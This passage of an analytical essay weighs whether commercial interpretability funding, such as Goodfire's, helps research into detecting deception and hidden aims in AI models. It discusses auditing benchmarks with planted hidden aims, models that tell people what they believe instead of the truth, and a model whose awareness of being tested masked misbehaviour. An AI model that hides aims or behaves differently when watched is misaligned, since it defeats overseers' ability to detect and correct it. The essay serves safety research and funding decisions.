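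The value of the feedback depends on what customers ask for. In a discussion of DeepMind's results, Marks, who worked on Anthropic's auditing game, attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody had anticipated. He thinks most of the rest comes from overseeing a model's thinking when no data can isolate the part of interest.

Suppose one model tells people what it believes, and another tells them what it thinks they believe. The two models may give the same answers whenever the person labelling the answers knows the truth, so no set of labelled answers will distinguish them. They would differ only on questions where the person is wrong, which the person can't label correctly. Looking inside the model might help, because the two would reach their answers differently.

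Most commercial jobs are nothing like this, because people can reliably label examples of personal data or requests for help with hacking. These jobs have taught researchers a lot about running probes but very little about cases without reliable labels, where interpretability may have its greatest advantage. (Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.)

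Debugging for AI developers provides better feedback, because developers often don't know what they are looking for. Goodfire's move from Ember to tools for people who train models is therefore good for safety, whatever the business reasons for it.

### Whether anyone pays to find deception

The strongest argument that commercial funding will draw research away from safety in the long run is that hardly anyone except frontier developers has a reason to pay for tools that detect deception. A shop that bought such a tool couldn't tell whether it worked. Frontier developers employ some of the world's best interpretability researchers, and Contrary Research names these in-house teams as one of Goodfire's main business risks. A start-up that specialised in detecting hidden aims would have perhaps half a dozen possible customers, most of which could do the work themselves.

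Developers may sometimes be willing to pay. OpenAI considered spending billions of dollars on Goodfire while dealing with its security breaches. But OpenAI's later arrangements fit the pessimistic view fairly well. Goodfire got the kind of debugging work that a company would buy, while Transluce, which takes no fee, got the job of checking whether OpenAI's tests capture deception.

A developer may also want less from a detector than the public does. It can stop funding the work once it has used the detector to find and fix the faults that threaten a release, even if the method would miss a better-hidden aim. More certainty would cost the company money and probably delay the product.

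Goodfire notes in its safety statement that it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors should weigh a public purpose alongside profit. This status gives them some legal protection if they turn down a lucrative project that would harm safety. But it doesn't require them to spend any particular amount on problems that customers ignore, and usually only shareholders can sue such a company for neglecting its purpose.

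### Whether interpretability could find it anyway

The dispute matters less if interpretability can't find hidden aims however much money it gets. Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. One of his reasons, mentioned by Contrary Research, is that nobody has an independent record of the concepts a model uses, so researchers can't check whether their tools have found them all.

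If he is right, a researcher who leaves this problem to build filters for personal data gives up less than the critics suppose. But an unreliable tool can still be worth having. If ordinary tests catch 60% of hidden aims and an internal tool catches 30% of the rest, the share that escapes falls from 40% to 28%. That improvement would not justify releasing a dangerous model, but it would be worth a few days' work. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one such tool. It only partly offset the model's awareness of the test, but it still found misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had scored at zero.

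Nanda's view is therefore an argument against funding interpretability as a guarantee of safety. It doesn't justify leaving the research to commercial customers, and his own team still works on it.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

These positions make different predictions, and there is already a little evidence on each.

| Claim | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial work helps safety | Tools built for customers help to find hidden aims | Goodfire's open dictionary made little difference in AuditBench |
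| Commercial money draws researchers away | Safety researchers who join companies change subject, and the total amount of safety work falls | Sharkey's team carried on, and Goodfire's safety output rose slightly |
| Interpretability can't reliably find hidden aims | Results on planted aims stay poor however much anyone spends | Most internal tools did poorly, though those that describe activations in words look better |

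The AuditBench result comes closest to a direct test of Ho's prediction, since Goodfire had made that dictionary for the same Llama model it offered through Ember. But one dictionary and one fairly weak agent are too little evidence to confirm or refute the prediction. A fairer test would include the probes and data-debugging tools that Goodfire has developed since.

On present evidence, commercial money has added a lot of work that does little for safety, but it has not visibly drawn much work away from safety. This is a milder problem than the critics describe. Still, Goodfire's $207 million is not evidence that anyone is funding the difficult work that safety needs, so a charity would be making a mistake if it cut its interpretability grants because "the market has it covered."

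Following researchers rather than papers would give better evidence of drift. Somebody could list the researchers who published on deception or hidden aims in 2024, note who employed them, and check every year what they work on. If those who joined companies changed subject much more often than those who stayed at universities and non-profits, that would support the critics. Those who joined companies may already have been losing interest in the subject, so it would help to ask them why they moved. This would take one person a few weeks a year.

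### What funders could do

Philanthropic and public funders can get the most from their money by paying for work that has no customers. Cheaper misuse probes and filters for personal data have customers, so they don't need grants. Test collections that mix models with planted aims and unaltered models do need them, because a vendor has little reason to build a test that its own product might fail.

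A funder could also act as the missing buyer by promising to pay for a tool that works. For example, it could offer $10 million for one that finds at least 80% of the planted aims in a new set of models while raising false alarms on no more than 5% of the unaltered ones. A separate group would train the models and keep them secret until the test. With 50 planted aims, a measured rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so 200 would be better. The prize would be under 7% of what Goodfire raised in February, and the funder would pay nothing if every tool failed. The main weakness of this approach is that a tool might find planted aims but miss natural ones, so the group would have to vary how it plants the aims.

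The funder could also pay for researchers inside a company, where they could use tools and models that a university doesn't have. Three people for two years would cost $3 million at the salary and computing costs assumed earlier. But the company might move its own safety staff to other projects and use the grant to replace them. Before signing, the funder should ask how many people at the company already work on concealment and require it to keep paying for at least that many.

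Investors who care about safety also have some influence. They could ask a company to publish each year how it divided its researchers' time between customers' projects, concealed misbehaviour and basic science. The company could do this without revealing any customer's secrets, and the figures would show whether commercial work was drawing research away from safety, which a list of papers can't show. Investors could also ask for a clause that lets auditors keep using the existing tools after a change of owner. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it could have stopped selling the tools to rival developers and outside auditors. Such a clause would be easy to add now, but very hard to get once somebody has offered $5 billion.
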